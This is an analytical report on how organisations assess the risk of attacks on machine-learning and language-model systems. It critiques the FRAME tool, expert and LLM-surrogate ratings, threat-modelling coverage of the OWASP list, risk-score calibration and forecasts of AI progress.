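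FRAME mistakenly counts an attack's success rate twice when it adjusts a risk score for a defence. To show the effect of retraining a model on attack examples, Shapira and colleagues multiplied the original score of 5.984 by the 30 per cent success rate that remained, which gave 1.795. But the original score already included a success rate of 74.8 per cent. Replacing that rate with 30 per cent would give 2.4. Under the published rule, even a defence that left the success rate at 74.8 per cent would lower the score to about 4.5.

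### Who judged the six tests

The six test systems were the e-mail scanner, the review scorer, the image ranker, a model that rates how relevant products are to a search, and two systems that manage mobile and satellite networks. Developers and researchers who worked on each system answered the questionnaire. They then saw the highest-ranked attacks and, in all six cases, broadly agreed that these were the most significant risks.

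Three experts on adversarial machine learning also reviewed each result. They read the system description and FRAME's output, discussed them and filled in one joint questionnaire. They rated overall accuracy between 8 and 10 out of 10, with an average of 9. Their ratings for the individual attacks averaged 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

These ratings probably overstate FRAME's accuracy. The experts saw the ranking before giving their opinion, which may have anchored their judgment. They also answered jointly, so the ratings don't show how much they disagreed at first. FRAME had calculated the ranking from the owners' answers about which damage would be worst, so the owners were partly rating their own earlier judgments.

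The experts had some criticisms. They recommended a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring might detect a large number. They also gave an average relevance of only 2 out of 10 to one attack in a top five, an attempt to reconstruct training data, although FRAME had also given it a low score.

A fairer test would have each expert rank the attacks alone, before seeing FRAME's output. It could also show some experts a random ranking. If that ranking got 8 out of 10, a 9 for FRAME would mean very little. But even a perfect result would show only that FRAME agrees with experts. If experts in this field overrate the elaborate attacks they study, a tool that matches their judgement will overrate them too.

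### Language models in place of experts

Experts are scarce, so some researchers, including Murray and colleagues, ask language models instead. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely language models reproduce the answers of people who work in security operations centres. It used GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small Llama models, and ran each test ten times.

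Six professionals answered a survey on the use of AI in their centres. Each model then answered as each of the six, using details such as their role and industry. The human answers varied widely. The models' answers matched them poorly, with a similarity of zero in most comparisons, and also had little in common with one another. Even when the same model answered as the same person, its answers only partly overlapped from run to run.

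Next, each model estimated how 20 practitioners had answered a survey about security alarms. This time the runs were almost identical. The answers were close to the human ones on a measure of overall similarity, but far off on the chi-square divergence, the sum of (P − Q)² / Q over all options, where P is the model's share for an option and Q is the human share.

This measure is very sensitive to rare answers. If 1 per cent of people choose an option and the model predicts 10 per cent, the error adds 0.81 to the sum. If 50 per cent choose it and the model predicts 59 per cent, the error adds only 0.016. The models did give too much weight to rare options. This matters to an assessor because the difference between 1 and 10 per cent can decide whether a company treats a risk.

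Finally, Giarimpampa and colleagues compared the models with yearly industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020, for which they found no survey. They added GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ended in 2021. None of the models followed the changes in people's answers, and they did no better on surveys from before their training ended. Overall, the models gave moderate, similar answers close to general best practice, even when playing very different people. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using the models to try out a questionnaire, but not to replace experts.

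The study is clearly limited as evidence about risk ratings. It compared the models with only six people, and those models are far behind current ones. The first survey also asked people about their own workplaces, so a human expert from another company might have matched their answers poorly too. A model that cannot estimate how many alerts a hospital's security team receives might still assess a described attack quite well.

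The lack of variety in a model's answers is a stronger objection. If the company asked a model ten times to rate the threat of poisoning and got ten 3s, the ratings would show that the model is consistent, not that ten experts agree. Six people might have given ratings anywhere from 2 to 5, and the reasons for the 5 could be the most useful part of the exercise.

### Threat lists and the threats they omit

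A structured method should at least stop an assessor from forgetting a threat. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested this with threat modelling, in which analysts draw a system's components and data flows and look for possible attacks on each. They searched the literature, narrowed 337 papers down to eight and chose three methods for systems with generative AI:

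- The AI-as-a-Service framework extends STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six general types of threat, to AI data, models and processes.
- ADMIn lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that draws on public databases of AI attacks.

The researchers applied all three to a small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports with language models. They then compared the results with the top ten risks for language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software security foundation. One of the ten did not apply to the system.

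| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption (exhausting computing resources) | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

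None of the three methods found more than four of the nine relevant categories. ADMIn found four, and the other two methods added none to those. The five that all three missed include excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it should have. Meta's support bot, which could send password reset links to attackers, shows how serious this can be.

"Found" in this table means that a method named a threat in that category, not that anyone discovered a working attack. The researchers decided which threats matched which categories and left out unclear matches. The comparison therefore measures coverage of a list that experts had voted on, and a method could score better by copying the list.

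Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on all seven questions, including how much effort regular use would take. All three methods got their lowest ratings for finding threats that involve people as well as technology. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that without help the team would not have noticed data leaks through cloud services.

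That comment suggests that structure can improve coverage for a team without specialist knowledge. But the participants had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings of effort were predictions. Nobody had asked the team to list threats beforehand, so the number of threats the methods added is unknown. The participants also wanted checklists, short training sessions and a link to their task-tracking system, and without these a good method might go unused.

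### Risk estimates checked against events

No published study appears to have compared organisations' risk ratings for attacks on their machine-learning systems with what happened later. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) comes closest, checking the order of the OWASP list against publicly reported incidents. This usefully tests the experts' vote, but that vote ranks risks for the whole industry rather than forecasting them for one company. Public reports also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so targeted poisoning could look rarer than it is.

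Studies of ordinary cybersecurity show that such tests are possible. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, estimated the likelihood of a data breach from the technologies visible on an organisation's website, and checked their model against several collections of incidents. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared likelihood scores with the incidents organisations recorded over six months. The scores explained 54 per cent of the variation in the number of incidents. The sample was probably only about 15 organisations, judging by the published standard error. Two organisations with almost the same score (0.891 and 0.887) had 30 and 49 incidents respectively.

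*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examines the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which automatically estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw within 30 days. Fewer than 20 per cent of the flaws that attackers exploited had been given a probability above 50 per cent beforehand, and 22 per cent had no score.

The missing scores are a weakness, but the low probabilities may be correct, because exploitation is rare. If 1,000 flaws each have a forecast probability of 5 per cent and attackers exploit 50 of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though none of the 50 had a probability above 50 per cent. To judge calibration, researchers also have to count the flaws that nobody exploited.

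### How forecasters misjudged AI

Forecasts of AI progress provide indirect evidence, because people wrote them down and the outcomes are now known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. The public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

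Some of the errors were very large:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
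| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were more optimistic than most but still far too low. Todd attributes this to expecting progress to fall back halfway towards its slower pace before 2024, and to misreading how test scores grow. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Todd corrected both mistakes in late 2025 and forecast better afterwards, which supports the idea that people learn from having their forecasts scored.

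Other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The exception was Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that Murray's team used, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The many misses on Todd's questions also amount to only a few independent ones, because one fast trend in AI raised nearly all the results.

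None of these questions was about attacks on a company's model, and faster progress helps defenders as well as attackers. But the errors matter for anyone who combines opinions, because averaging reduces errors that point in different directions, and most of these pointed the same way. If ten assessors all rely on an outdated idea of what AI can do for a fraudster, their average will be outdated too. A fixed tool has the same problem unless somebody updates it. Shapira and colleagues designed their database to take in new papers automatically, but a success rate from 2015 still reflects attacks made without modern AI.

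### Consistency, coverage and accuracy

Structure should make assessments more consistent, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this by having two people separately answer the questionnaire for the same system. CVSS is also highly structured, yet its users often changed their ratings. The company could run this test in an afternoon by having an engineer and the analyst each fill in the questionnaire. Any differences between their answers would show which facts to check.

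There is a stronger case that structured assessments cover more threats. A questionnaire that requires every owner to state who can change the training data will at least raise the subject of data poisoning at companies that have never heard of it. The company should complete it once assuming the attacker is an outsider and once assuming the attacker is a fraudster with a hijacked mailbox. The company should also look for threats the questionnaire omits, since all three threat-modelling methods missed the same five categories.

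Nobody has shown that these tools estimate risk more accurately than an assessor using a five-point scale. The company could test part of the claim by hiring testers to try FRAME's top five attacks and five randomly chosen lower-ranked ones on a copy of the filter. The testers would have a week for each attack and wouldn't know the ranking. If all of the top five worked and none of the others did, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). If four of the top five and one of the others worked, the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.10), so several companies would have to pool their results.

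The testers should also try the attacks that the assessor ranked highest when working without FRAME, because FRAME is only worth using if it does better than the assessor alone.
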